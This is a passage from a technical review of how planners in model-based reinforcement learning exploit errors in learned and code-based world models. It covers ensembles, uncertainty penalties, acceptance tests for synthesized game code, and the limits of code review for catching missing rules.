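The noise makes fireballs in the model less predictable than real ones, and sometimes the player dies for no visible reason. At a temperature τ of 1.30, the simulated game is so hard that the controller's average score drops and it plays more cautiously, which shows in the narrower spread of its scores. Someone also has to choose the temperature, and scores in the model can't guide that choice, because they fall steadily as τ rises while the real score peaks at 1.15. Finding that peak took hundreds of runs of the real game, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

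A deterministic program like the one for the corridor has no temperature to raise. It always lets the agent through the locked door, and adding random noise would disturb its correct rules as much as the incorrect one.

The same problem occurs in robots that use visual foresight, a method described in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020). The robot records video of itself pushing objects, and a network learns from the video to predict how the picture will change under each action. A planner then searches for actions whose predicted result comes closest to a goal that a person sets, for example with a picture. Ibarz and colleagues report that the planner could exploit errors in both the predictions and the reward, which made the robot's performance inconsistent.

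### Ensembles

Temperature adds noise everywhere, including in places where the model is accurate. Later methods try to locate the places where it isn't. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, set out the reasoning behind them. (It is a position paper, and much of the evidence in it comes from the group's own methods.) They treat exploitation as overestimation. With J(π) again for the value of a policy in the environment and Ĵ(π) for its value in the model,

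J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − C,

so a policy can turn out worse than the model predicts by at most C. If the agent simulates up to time T and uses the model only within some region of states and actions, C is proportional to

δ · (1 + 2γ + 3γ² + … + (T + 1)γ^T),

where δ is the largest total variation distance between prediction and truth inside the region. The safe horizon of Bhamidipaty and colleagues uses the largest error anywhere. Here errors outside the region do not count, provided that the agent really stays out. That leaves two ways to shrink C, which are to simulate fewer steps or to restrict the model to a region where it is accurate.

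The second needs a way to tell where the model is accurate without knowing the truth. This is usually an *ensemble*, a set of networks that learn the same task from differently resampled copies of the same data. Each network predicts a bell curve for the next state. The networks are forced to agree where data is plentiful, but not elsewhere. For example, five networks predicting where a dash will take the agent might give 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 in familiar territory, a variance of 0.004. At an unfamiliar spot they might give 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, a variance of 0.5.

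An ensemble of networks that each predict a probability curve separates two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is chance in the environment itself, and it appears in the width of each network's predicted curve. *Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance due to lack of data, and it appears as disagreement between the networks. Only epistemic uncertainty indicates model error, and more data reduces it.

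A common way to simulate with an ensemble, dating from 2018, is to pick one of its networks at random for each step. An action sequence that relies on a mistake only one network makes then tends to fail when another takes over. But this method treats the model's uncertainty about the environment as if it were randomness in the environment, and the added randomness builds up with every step. Frauenknecht and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional random walk, where the simulated paths spread much wider than the real ones.

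Their own method, Infoprop, keeps the two apart. It merges the networks' predictions into one estimate, in which the more confident networks count for more, and uses their remaining disagreement to calculate how much information about the real environment each simulated step loses. If u stands for that loss, a simulation may continue only as long as

u(s, a) < κ₁ at the current step, and the sum of u over all steps so far ≤ κ₂.

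The first threshold stops the simulation when it enters unfamiliar territory. The second stops it when many small losses have added up.

All of this assumes that the networks disagree more where their predictions are less accurate. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume this only for networks with enough capacity to represent the environment. The networks must also make different mistakes, since an error they all share produces no disagreement. The method is best developed for robots whose state consists of measurements such as joint angles. Frauenknecht and colleagues call uncertainty estimation underexplored for models that work on a compressed version of camera images, as the Doom model did.

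### Short simulations and replanning

Simulating only a few steps is a cruder defence. It works because the bracket in the formula for C grows quickly with the number of steps. Without discounting, it adds up to 15 for five steps and 1,275 for fifty. However, an agent that looks five steps ahead cannot see a reward ten steps away. Many agents make up for this with a *value function*, a network that estimates the total reward still to come after the last simulated step, but the planner can exploit errors in that estimate too.

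Agents usually combine short simulations with replanning. In *model predictive control*, the agent plans a few steps ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the real result and plans again from there. Each plan therefore starts from a true state, and small errors have little time to accumulate.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) tests a planner that uses a small search on 24 simulated robot tasks. At each step a learned policy proposes five sequences of three actions. The planner adjusts each sequence slightly in the direction that raises its predicted return, then executes the first action of the best one. This takes 15 calls to the world model, compared with 9,216 for the planner it replaces, which samples hundreds of sequences and refines them over several rounds. Spieler and Behnke suggest that their planner suffers less from model errors because it stays close to actions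 the policy would have chosen anyway, and so relies less on predictions for unfamiliar situations. Performance on some tasks fell when they gave it a longer horizon or more rounds of adjustment, and they think this may be because the model was inaccurate.

Replanning corrects drift but not a wrong rule. In the corridor, an agent that replans after every action dashes at the locked door, sees that it is still at cell 2, runs the same search on the same program, and dashes at the door again. It repeats this until something changes the model.

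### Penalties and dead ends

Another defence is to let the planner go where the model is uncertain but charge it for doing so. Dream-MPC has an ensemble of value functions, q₁ to q_M, and measures uncertainty at each step as

u = mean(q₁, …, q_M) × standard deviation(q₁, …, q_M).

It then scores a sequence of H actions by

Σ (γ^h · r_h − λ·u_h) + γ^H · q_H − λ·u_H,

where the sum runs over the simulated steps h, r_h is the predicted reward, q_H is the estimated value of the final state, and λ is a constant, here 0.01, that sets the price of uncertainty.

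On a task in which a simulated dog has to run, Spieler and Behnke found that episodes with more disagreement among the value functions, their measure of uncertainty, tended to have lower returns. The rank correlation between disagreement and return was −0.80 with their own planner, −0.88 with the larger sampling planner and −0.93 with the policy alone.

Turning this into a useful penalty is harder. When Spieler and Behnke removed the penalty from Dream-MPC in four tasks, three scores fell by about 1 to 3 per cent and the fourth rose. They found the penalty more important when the planner was also used during training. They also added it to two existing agents. BMPC, which has the better policy, improved a little on two of three groups of tasks, while TD-MPC2 got worse on all three. TD-MPC2's average on the humanoid robot tasks fell from 761 to 166. Nearly all of that loss came from one task,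 reaching for a point with the left hand, where the score dropped from 5,037 to 399. The formula may explain this. If all rewards were ten times larger, the mean and standard deviation would be too, so the penalty would grow a hundredfold and the return only tenfold. With a fixed λ, the penalty is therefore much larger relative to the return on a task with scores in the thousands.

A puzzle poses a more basic problem, because there may be no uncertainty penalty that makes the planner choose the genuine plan. Suppose a neural ensemble replaces the corridor program and is equally unsure about every move that ends at the door or beyond it. The false plan contains two such moves and the genuine plan three. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of c for each such move, discounted like a reward, the false plan is worth 0.81 − 1.71c and the genuine one 0.48 − 1.60c. If c is below about 0.47, the planner returns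 the false plan. If c is higher, both plans have negative value, and the best choice in the model is to stay put. The ensemble would help only if its networks were much less sure about the dash through the door than about the cells behind it.

A stricter variant replaces the penalty with an *absorbing state*. Whenever the simulated agent tries a move on which the ensemble's predictions disagree too much, it enters a state that it can never leave and that gives zero or negative reward. In the corridor this makes both plans worthless. The robot methods that Frauenknecht and colleagues describe for avoiding accidents do something similar, since they treat leaving the well-known region as a failure, like falling over. That makes sense for a robot that earns some reward for every second it stays upright, because it can earn reward in familiar territory, whereas a puzzle gives reward only at a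 goal the agent has never reached.

### Fresh data where the policy goes

The defences described so far try to keep the agent away from the model's mistakes without correcting them. Correcting a mistake requires data from the part of the environment where it occurs. Ha and Schmidhuber outlined a loop that runs the current controller in the real game, stores what happens, retrains the world model on it, retrains the controller inside the new model, and repeats. One round was enough for their tasks, but they expected harder tasks to need more, because an agent may have to acquire some skill before it can reach parts of the environment. They also proposed rewarding the agent for visiting places where the model predicts badly. This is the reverse of an uncertainty penalty, because states that are risky to plan through are also useful to visit for data.

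Frauenknecht and colleagues resolve this by letting the trusted region grow. In their main example, a small unicycle robot called the Mini Wheelbot learns to race. The robot drives, and an ensemble learns from the new data. A controller then trains in thousands of simulated runs that stay where the ensemble is confident, and the improved controller goes back on the robot. After 11 minutes of real driving, the controller clearly outperformed a conventional model predictive controller.

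For robots that could damage themselves, Frauenknecht and colleagues add a second policy as a safety filter, which replaces a dangerous action with the nearest safe one. An action counts as dangerous if it leads to an accident or into poorly known territory. The filter becomes less restrictive as data accumulates. They report a hundred times fewer failures than with methods that only limit the expected number of failures, though the filter has no rigorous guarantee.

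### Measuring exploitation by the gap in return

One sign that a planner is exploiting its model is that the model predicts a much higher return than the agent actually gets. Spieler and Behnke compared the two returns on one task, Acrobot Swingup, in which a pendulum with two joints has to be swung upright, using three training runs and ten test episodes for each. They describe the differences as "quite small" and attribute this to the short prediction horizon and replanning at each step. The uncertainty penalty played no part because they left it out of this version of their method, which they built on an older agent called Dreamer.

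The result is somewhat reassuring, but the test was not severe, because this version averaged only 147 of a possible 1,000 points on the task. If a model predicts a low return and the agent then earns one, the gap is small even if the model is wrong about how to earn more. The gap also covers only what the agent did, so it cannot reveal pessimistic errors.

The Doom table shows the same limitation. At τ = 0.10, the controller's score in the model is 1,893 steps higher than its real score, which is clear exploitation. At 1.15 the score in the model is 174 steps lower than the real one, and at 1.30 it is only 21 steps lower. Although the gap is smallest at 1.30, the controller trained at 1.15 survived 339 steps longer in the real game.

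### Lookahead through code and through a language model

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, a preprint by Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), compares planning through several kinds of model, including code. The researchers built a small simulation of a software team that can ship features, fix bugs or clean up its code. Shipping adds technical debt, and one rule adds a quarter of the debt, rounded down, to the number of bugs. After 12 steps, the score is the number of features shipped, minus the bugs, minus half the debt.

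One comparison used models trained on 10,000 random transitions in two small rule-based environments. A standard neural network predicted 70 per cent of the test transitions exactly, and planning with it gave a return of −2.6. Another trained model was right 75 per cent of the time and gave a return of 5.6, while a correct program gave 7.5. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute the poor results to lookahead, which steered the agent into states that the training data did not cover. Whether the errors lay in the states the planner reached probably mattered more than the five-point difference in average accuracy, which is unlikely to explain a difference of eight in return.

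The other comparison was between a program and a language model that predicted each next state directly. Both had the same written rules. At every step, the planner tried all action sequences up to a fixed depth, then took the first action of the best one in the real simulation. Planning with the program scored 7.5, the same as planning with the true rules. A simple rule of thumb that used no model scored 5.0, random actions averaged 3.8, and planning with the language model scored 0.0.

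The experiment doesn't fully support Schwoebel and colleagues' conclusion that planning through an unverified model is worse than not planning. The planner looked three steps ahead with the program but only two with the language model, because the language model was much slower (86 seconds for the whole episode, against 0.03). The planner also treated any unreadable reply from the language model as a prediction that nothing would change, so the score of 0.0 mixes false predictions with badly formatted replies. If most replies were unreadable, every action would have appeared to do nothing, and the planner would have had no basis for choosing between them. That failure would not be model exploitation. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge the problem with unreadable replies and have since changed their script to count them, but they maintain that their conclusion does not depend on it.

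The comparison also covers only one environment and one small language model that runs on a laptop, and the preprint comes from the makers of the software that generates the programs. A language model that predicts states more reliably, or simply formats them properly, might do much better. A language model wrote the program from a full statement of the rules, so it didn't have to infer them from observations. The program matched the true simulation exactly in every test rollout, so the planner had no bug to find.

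## How can code that passes every test still mislead the planner?

Schwoebel and colleagues could check their program against the true simulation wherever they liked, but an agent usually can't. It can check only that its program reproduces a record of transitions, and it then lets a planner query the program far outside that record.

Let E be the set of state-action pairs where the program is wrong. The replay check exposes the program if the record contains a pair in E, and the planner gets a false prediction if it queries one. The record and the queries come from different behaviour, so one can be much more likely than the other to include a pair in E. The record usually comes from random play or an agent's early exploration. In a chess-like game, random players blunder early, so the record holds many openings and few endgames, while the planner searches toward positions that win or lose.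 In the corridor, E contained only the dash through the locked door, which the planner's search reached but the record did not include.

### What an acceptance test compares

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, built an agent for ten two-player games, four of which they invented so that the language model could not have seen them in training. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the rules as text and a record of five games between random players, and writes a program that simulates the game. Each transition in the record yields several tests, which check that the program runs without an error and reproduces the next state, what the players observe, the reward and the legal moves. The share of tests the program passes is its transition accuracy. The system returns failed tests to the language model, accepts the program when its accuracy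 reaches 1.0, and gives up after 500 calls to the language model.

Lehrach and colleagues then tested the programs on 10,000 fresh transitions from 100 new games, in which each player either moved at random or planned with the game's true code. The programs for all five games without hidden information had scored 1.0 on the record. On the fresh transitions, four of them scored 1.0 again and the Backgammon program scored 0.9993. The drop was larger for some games with hidden information. The programs for Bargaining, Leduc poker and Hand of War had also reproduced their records perfectly, but they scored 0.983, 0.998 and 0.981 on the fresh transitions. So a perfect score on five random games did not guarantee a perfect program, though the remaining errors were few.

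A few errors in the code may be enough to make a planner lose. Lehrach and colleagues also played each agent against a planner that used the true code, and they describe the two as similarly good in every game without hidden information. Their detailed results support this in four games but not in Backgammon, where the agent with the synthesized program won only 8 per cent of its games when it moved first and 7 per cent when it moved second. About seven in 10,000 of the program's predictions on fresh transitions were wrong, and a planner that runs 1,000 simulations per move may meet such errors often. The dice are another possible cause, because the tests compare single outcomes and a program could pass them with the wrong odds for each roll. The results don't separate these explanations, and some other difference between the two agents could also be responsible.

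In gin rummy, the failure was easier to detect from the tests. After 500 calls, the programs passed only 78 per cent of them. The agent forfeited 94 per cent of its games against the planner that used the true code, because its own code crashed or it tried an illegal move.

The abstract of *Code World Models for General Game Playing* lists verifiability as an advantage of code, but adds that this is "contingent on the correctness of the synthesized model". *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that tree search can use a generated game as soon as the code runs, provided the code implements the rules correctly. Testing the code on a few random games is not enough to determine whether the rules are correct.

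### Accuracy and return in 2024

Dainese and colleagues had already found that accuracy on a record was an unreliable guide to planning. They measured how well an agent did with the written program by its *normalized return*,

(R_code − R_random) / (R_true − R_random),

where R_code is the return from planning with the program, R_true the return from planning with the true environment, and R_random the return from random play. Random play scores 0 and planning with a perfect model scores 1. The GPT-4 Turbo programs with an average accuracy of 0.91, for environments with a short list of actions, had a normalized return of 0.81. Those with an accuracy of 0.40, for continuous actions, had 0.26.

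The gap was widest in a simplified version of Read to Fight Monsters, a grid game in which the player works out from a written manual which item defeats which monster. GPT-4 Turbo's programs for this game, which varied by method and number of attempts, had accuracies of 0.33, 0.64, 0.71 and 1.00 and normalized returns of 0.22, −0.06, 0.31 and 1.00, respectively. With only ten episodes for each program, the differences among the three imperfect ones mean little, but all three had returns far below the perfect one's.

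Dainese and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the states that end an episode, especially those that end it in success. These are rare in the record, so a program can get them wrong and lose almost no accuracy. Suppose a record has 1,000 transitions and five of them end in success. A program that predicts every next state correctly but never registers success loses two thirds of a point on each of the five, because it misses the reward and the end of the episode. Its accuracy is still 0.997, but it never gives the planner a reward to search for.

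These results come from a time when language models often failed to write a program that passed its tests, so the planner used code with known faults. More recent models pass such tests on familiar games at the first attempt, so attention has shifted to what happens after the code passes.

### Games in which the test was enough

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a single-author preprint, studies that problem, and its first results support the test. Two small OpenAI models each wrote five programs for each of three games: tic-tac-toe on a 6 × 6 board with four in a row to win, a chess-like game from Lehrach and colleagues' paper, and Trike, a little-known game of placing discs. The models had the full rules and a record of 40 random games, and the same record was used to test the programs. Of the 30 programs, 23 passed.

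Aguilar Martín compared each program's accuracy on the random games with its accuracy on the states that a tree search visited. The two never differed by more than 0.008, and for most games the difference was zero to three decimal places. Any program that was wrong on the states the search visited had already failed the test. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, a check of every reachable state found no error that could affect play. When Aguilar Martín withheld the rules and gave the language model just the recorded games, only 2 of 15 programs passed. Both were for the tic-tac-toe variant, and both were also accurate on the states the search visited.

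A bug can pass the test and still do harm only if it affects situations that random players almost never reach but skilled players often do. Small games have few such situations. Aguilar Martín tested six added rules, five in Connect Four and one in the chess-like game, and measured how often each decided a random game and how much worse a planner did without it. The four rules that decided between 12 and 75 per cent of random games had a strong effect on skilled play. A rule that decided 3 per cent had a weak effect, and a rule that never came up in random play had none. In these cases, anything a planner could force also happened by accident in random play.

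### A rule that random play seldom meets

The chess-like game was more useful when Aguilar Martín looked at how long its games last. Two players command infantry, cavalry and a general on a 5 × 5 board, and whoever captures the enemy general wins. A game that reaches 100 plies (single moves by either player) is a draw. When two tree-search agents played each other, 43 per cent of games reached that limit, compared with 3 per cent of games between random players.

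Aguilar Martín then added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals are still alive at 100 plies. Of 3,000 random games, 5.2 per cent reached that limit, but most of those were still draws because both sides had the same number of pieces. The tiebreak decided 76 games, or 2.5 per cent of the total.

According to the preprint, the tiebreak decides about half of skilled games. That is hard to reconcile with its other figures, because the tiebreak can only decide games that reach the limit. In the original game 43 per cent did, and in a later run of 120 games with a weaker search only 27.5 per cent did. Even in that later run, skilled players reached the limit about four times as often as random ones.

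In the main experiment, two agents played the game with the tiebreak in force, both using the same tree search with 600 simulations per move. One planned with the true code. The other planned with hand-written code that was correct except that it lacked the tiebreak, so it scored every game that reached the limit as a draw. With a draw counted as half a win, the agent whose code lacked the tiebreak scored 0.404. The baseline score, with both agents using the true code, was 0.495, so the missing rule lowered the score by 0.091.

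Each of the two pairings played 2,400 games, in 20 runs of 120. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 0.384 to 0.424 and 0.475 to 0.515, do not overlap. The gap between the pairings ranged from zero in two runs to 0.19 in another. A stricter analysis, which treats each run rather than each game as one observation, puts the average gap between 0.065 and 0.117.

Synthesized programs that lacked the tiebreak still scored very well on average accuracy, the usual measure, agreeing with the true game on more than 98 per cent of the states their own planner visited. Fewer than 1 per cent of those states were games at the limit with unequal material, so errors there barely lowered the average.

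A player can lose in this way just by not knowing a rule, without following a plan that works only in the model. When one player is a piece ahead at 100 plies, the faulty code predicts a draw where the real game gives that player a win. This error is optimistic for the player who is behind, and steering for the draw means following a false plan. For the player who is ahead, the error is pessimistic. That player has no reason to protect the lead, and may trade pieces away or take risks to capture the general. It is unclear from the scores how much of the 0.091 comes from each error.

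The hand-written code shows that the rule matters. To test whether synthesized code fails the same way, Aguilar Martín had GPT-5.4-mini write 20 programs from a rulebook that left out the tiebreak and 20 from the complete one. Each program had a record of 40 random games and up to five rounds of repair. For each program that passed, a planner using it then played 120 games against a planner using the true code.

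| Rulebook | Programs that passed the test | Score of those that passed | Cost against the fair baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiebreak left out | 9 of 20 | 0.345 | 0.154 |
| Complete | 20 of 20 | 0.471 | 0.024 |

Ten of the records for the incomplete rulebook happened to contain at least one game decided by the tiebreak. No program written from these records could reproduce them, and accuracy stalled between 0.83 and 0.999. The other ten records contained no such game. Nine of the programs written from them passed, and the tenth failed because it got the rest of the game wrong. All nine that passed scored 0.11 to 0.19 below the baseline.

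The synthesized programs lost more than the hand-written one, presumably because they had other faults too. The programs from the complete rulebook also fell slightly short of the baseline, which supports this explanation.

Aguilar Martín chose the tiebreak because it was rare in random play and decisive in skilled play, and deliberately left it out of the rulebook. The experiment shows that a program can pass and still lose, but gives no idea how often this happens in games that nobody designed for the purpose. The results for the complete rulebook suggest that it is uncommon when the language model has all the rules. Agents for ARC-AGI-3 start with no rules at all, so they are closer to the incomplete case, though they can keep checking their program as they play. (Recorded examples of the tiebreak did not lead the language model to add it, which bears on how well repair works.)

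### How many random games does a test need?

A short calculation predicts how often the test fails to catch the omission. Let r be the probability that a single random game reveals the missing rule, and let N be the number of independent random games in the test. One game fails to reveal the rule with probability 1 − r, so all N fail with probability (1 − r)^N. In that case the faulty program reaches the planner and lowers its score by some average amount, the cost. Otherwise the test rejects the program and it does no harm. The expected harm is therefore

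harm = cost × (1 − r)^N.

For the tiebreak, r, the chance that one random game reveals it, is 0.0253. The probability that 40 random games all miss it is 0.9747⁴⁰, or about 0.36, so about 7 records out of 20 should miss it. Ten did, which is within the range of chance. The expected harm is 0.091 × 0.36 ≈ 0.033.

Bringing the probability of a miss below 1 per cent takes about 180 games, since N must exceed ln 0.01 / ln 0.9747. For a rare rule that shows up in a fraction r of random games, the number is roughly 4.6/r, so a rule that shows up in one game in a thousand takes about 4,600. Lehrach and colleagues tested on five random games, which would miss the tiebreak 88 per cent of the time, but the test was less necessary for them because their language model had the complete rules.

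Aguilar Martín varied r by changing the ply limit. Random players have more chances to reach the end of a game that stops after 60 plies than of one that runs to 140. The table uses the measured cost of 0.091 throughout.

| Limit in plies | Random games the tiebreak decides (r) | Chance that 40 games miss it | Expected harm | Games needed for a miss below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 41 |
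| 80 | 5.6% | 0.10 | 0.009 | 80 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.36 | 0.033 | 180 |
| 120 | 1.1% | 0.63 | 0.058 | about 405 |
| 140 | 0.7% | 0.77 | 0.070 | about 690 |

If the world-model code is missing a common rule, the test usually catches the omission, so the harm to the planner stays close to zero. As the rule becomes too rare for the test to catch, the harm climbs towards what it would be without the test.

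In the harm law, the cost is the same at every limit, which is only an approximation. It holds if skilled players reach the limit about equally often wherever it is set. In runs of 120 games, they reached limits of 30, 60 and 100 plies in 18.3, 24.2 and 27.5 per cent of games, and differences this small could be due to chance. Random players reached the 30-ply limit in 44.2 per cent of games and the 100-ply limit in 6.7 per cent.

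N counts games and not transitions, and only fresh games count. Forty random games average 32 plies each, so the record has nearly 1,300 transitions, which sounds like a thorough test. But it gives only 40 chances to see how a game ends. Rerunning the same 40 games after every repair adds none. (In Beacon, a game that the preprint builds for the purpose, even 2,000 random games are not enough.)

### How often the search queries the wrong region

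The cost in the harm law comes from measurement, but Aguilar Martín also proves an upper limit on it. Imagine the same planner playing one game twice, against the same opponent and with the same random numbers, first with the true code and then with the faulty code. The two versions of the code give the same answers until the search first queries a pair in E. Up to that point, the planner makes the same moves in both games and the opponent makes the same replies. If the search never queries E, the two games are identical from start to finish. If it does, the results can differ by at most 1, the difference between a loss and a win. Averaging over many games gives

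cost ≤ μ(E),

where μ(E) is the probability that the search queries E at least once during a game.

For deterministic code, a single wrong transition reduces Bhamidipaty and colleagues' safe horizon to almost nothing. The query bound improves on this in one way: it depends on how often the planner queries the wrong transition, so an error the search never reaches does not add to the bound. In the corridor, the search always queries the faulty dash, so μ(E) is 1. An agent that simply carries out the false plan never reaches the goal, so its cost is also 1.

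The bound is much looser in the chess-like game. Aguilar Martín compares the cost of 0.091 with the 27.5 per cent of skilled games that reach the limit, and suggests that the missing tiebreak changes the result in about a third of those. But the search also queries many positions that the real game never reaches. This planner finishes each simulated game with random moves, and about 2.5 per cent of random games end in a win on material. The 600 simulations before the first move should therefore already include about 15 such endings. That makes μ(E) practically 1, so the bound allows a cost of up to 1.

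The test uses 40 random games and misses the tiebreak about a third of the time. The planner simulates 600 games for one move, and by the same arithmetic, the chance that it never reaches an ending where the tiebreak applies is less than one in a million. The faulty code gives the wrong result in every such ending. A test of 600 real games would almost certainly have caught the omission, but it would have used many more real actions.

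The bound is more useful when a planner searches a narrow part of the model, for instance by looking only a few steps ahead. Applying it still requires knowing where E is, and an agent that knew that could correct the code. The agent does know which states its planner queried, so those states are an obvious place to test the program.

### Testing the model on the states the planner visits

A test on those states needs an environment that can return to an earlier state and try a different action. Atari emulators can do this, and *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test synthesized world models of the games Skiing, Assault, Alien and Montezuma's Revenge. A language model writes each program from a selection of recorded transitions and a file describing the game's objects, actions and layout. Dong and colleagues keep the candidate that predicts held-out transitions most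 accurately. These programs are imperfect, so the experiments show how accuracy changes between sets of states, not what happens after a perfect score.

The planner is another language model, which receives the program's prediction for every available action before each move and then picks an action. The evaluation also saves the emulator's state and tries every action in both the emulator and the program, holding each for 8 frames, or 16 in Skiing. A prediction counts as correct only if it puts the player's character at exactly the same pixel as the emulator does. Dong and colleagues report this accuracy on states from the games used to write the program, on states from a separate session of random play, and on the states the planner visited. The table gives the figures for the action taken, with the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder as the planner.

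| Game | States used to write the program | States from new random play | States the planner visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Assault | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Alien | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

In Skiing, a program that made no errors on its own record was wrong about 91 per cent of the moves the planner made. Accuracy fell little in Assault, and in Alien and Montezuma's Revenge the program did better on the planner's states than on new random ones. Accuracy on random play is therefore a poor estimate of accuracy during planning, and it can be too high or too low.

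Dong and colleagues also compare prediction accuracy for the action the planner chose with the average over all available actions. If the planner were picking out optimistic errors, accuracy should be lower for the chosen actions. With Qwen3-Coder, that was true only in Skiing, where accuracy was 0.09 for chosen actions and 0.15 on average. Accuracy was higher for the chosen actions in Alien, Montezuma's Revenge and Assault, where it was 0.95 against an average of 0.87. This is weak evidence against model exploitation in general, because a language model that chooses among a few one-move predictions is not searching hard for the highest reward.

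Better accuracy did not reliably bring better play. Dong and colleagues compared their programs with a language model that predicts the next state directly and with an older method that combines many small programs. Over 56 comparisons, the more accurate source of predictions did better in the game 16 times, worse 12 times, and the same 28 times. The split between better and worse is close to what chance would give. They take the results to confirm that accuracy is a useful stand-in for success because the more accurate source did at least as well 44 times, but that count includes the 28 ties.

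As the planner in Montezuma's Revenge, Qwen3-Coder reached five of eight subgoals with every learned source of predictions, although accuracy for the chosen action ranged from 0.00 to 0.49. It also reached five with the emulator's predictions, so the planner was probably the limiting factor. Claude Sonnet 4 reached all eight subgoals with the emulator's predictions and five with each of the three learned sources.

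The measure also covers only the position of the player's character. A program could predict that position perfectly and still be wrong about whether an enemy kills the character or a key opens a door, and errors like these produce false plans. The method is harder to use outside an emulator. In ARC-AGI-3, real actions lower the score, so an agent cannot check every option in every state its planner considers.

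## Are the mistakes easier to find when the model is readable code?

Researchers found the bugs in the last section by comparing the program with the true game. An agent in an unfamiliar game has no copy of the true game, but it has the text of its own program. Tang and colleagues count readability among WorldCoder's advantages because people can audit what the system has learned when it is written in a programming language, which is made for people to read. Li and colleagues add that anyone can replay a program and verify it independently of the language model that wrote it. Schwoebel and colleagues call neural world models opaque because nobody can inspect, edit or audit their weights.

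The case for code is that a reader can spot mistakes in the text, every prediction is exactly right or exactly wrong, and a wrong prediction can be traced to the line that caused it. All three claims hold for some bugs, but often not for the ones that mislead a planner.

### Exact predictions and faulty lines

The claim about exactness mostly holds. When the corridor program puts the agent at cell 4 and the screen shows it at cell 2, nobody has to decide whether the difference is big enough to matter. With a neural model, a tester has to choose a tolerance and can miss real mistakes that fall within it. But exactness helps only with transitions someone has observed, and the agent had not yet tried the dash through the door.

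Tracing a failure to a line works less well. Once the agent has bumped into the door, it can rerun the dash function for that move and see which lines ran. The function computes the landing cell, checks that it is floor and not the door, and returns it. This narrows the search from the whole program to a few lines, but each of those lines does what its comment describes, because the fault is a missing condition.

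Software testers often measure *coverage*, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests has run, to find code that might contain a bug. In the corridor, coverage is misleading. The recorded dashes never ended on the door, so the line that stops such a dash has never run, but that line is correct. The faulty prediction uses only lines that the recorded dashes did run.

### What a reader can and cannot see

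Reading code works best for finding lines that are obviously wrong. If the language model had written "has the key" where it meant "does not have the key", the door would open only to agents without a key, and most programmers would notice. A missing rule is harder to find because no line looks wrong. In the chess-like game, the faulty code returned a draw at 100 plies instead of applying a tiebreak. Many games end in a draw that way, so a reader who didn't know about the tiebreak would see nothing odd.

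*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes the same imbalance in lists that language models write. A reviewer can find a wrong entry by checking it, but to find a missing one the reviewer has to come up with it, which repeats the writer's task. A reviewer may well notice an omission, but cannot certify that there are none without some guarantee of having covered everything. Many of the additions that reviewers suggested in the preprint's experiments were wrong. A model with 72 billion parameters proposed an average of 5.46 spurious additions per list.

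*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tests reviewers on code changes from which the researchers had deleted something, such as an import, the body of a function, or one branch of the logic. The preprint describes the missing branch as the hardest case, because the code still runs and its syntax looks fine. Another of its examples is a check that should accept only True or False. The line looks correct, but it also accepts 1, because Python treats 1 as equal to True.

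The dash function also has a missing condition, but a reader has a fair chance of spotting it, because everyone knows that a locked door should block the way. Mistakes like this are easier to find when the reader knows the rule from somewhere other than the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) tested this with small Python functions that each contained one planted bug. Claude, Anthropic's language model, reviewed each function five times without a specification. It caught all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early, every time.

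The next five functions each broke a professional convention, such as how to divide an insurance premium over a year. Claude caught three of these bugs every time, one four times out of five, and one never. In the one it always missed, the code estimated an interest rate between two known points with a straight line, where bond traders use a logarithmic formula. In all five reviews, Claude called this method correct and objected to something else. In a first run, comments in the code had stated the conventions, so Claude could compare the code with them. Zietsman had to replace the comments and start again.

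A third set went to four reviewing tools from different companies. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught the swap in all five reviews, and the other three tools never did. No tool noticed that another function lacked a rule about which diagnosis codes a hospital may list first. Tools that lacked knowledge of the relevant convention missed both a wrong line in plain view and a missing rule. One independent researcher planted these 15 bugs to test a hypothesis, so the percentages mean little, but the bugs show how a review can fail on clean code. A game invented for a benchmark has many conventions that appear nowhere else, although many of them will resemble familiar ones such as doors and keys.

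### How many bugs do reviewers catch?

Larger studies of ordinary software give a better idea of the rates. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 code changes from 98 public projects, each of which introduced a bug that people later confirmed. An agent reviewed each change with the project available and no hint that anything was wrong. A panel of three language models judged whether any of the agent's first five comments identified the known bug.

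The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9 per cent of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, had found 47.7 per cent. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change went in and missed the other half, so human review scores about 50 per cent by construction. Human reviewers and the best agent together would have caught 82.1 per cent.

Those are good odds, and they are improving quickly, but they depend on the kind of bug. The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it took knowledge of the project, a look at other files or a test run. Bugs in longer changes were harder to catch. On two large private code bases at one company, performance dropped by up to 25.5 per cent, partly because only 22.8 per cent of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 per cent in the public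 projects.

A synthesized world model has no surrounding project to consult. The agent can read all of its code, but the rules that would show the code to be wrong are in the environment, so the model's worst bugs resemble the harder group of bugs. The agents also rarely ran code. Opus 5 executed something in only 9.7 per cent of its turns and spent most of the rest reading and searching. Its reviews contained about six findings each, and an agent without the true game would have to test them one by one.

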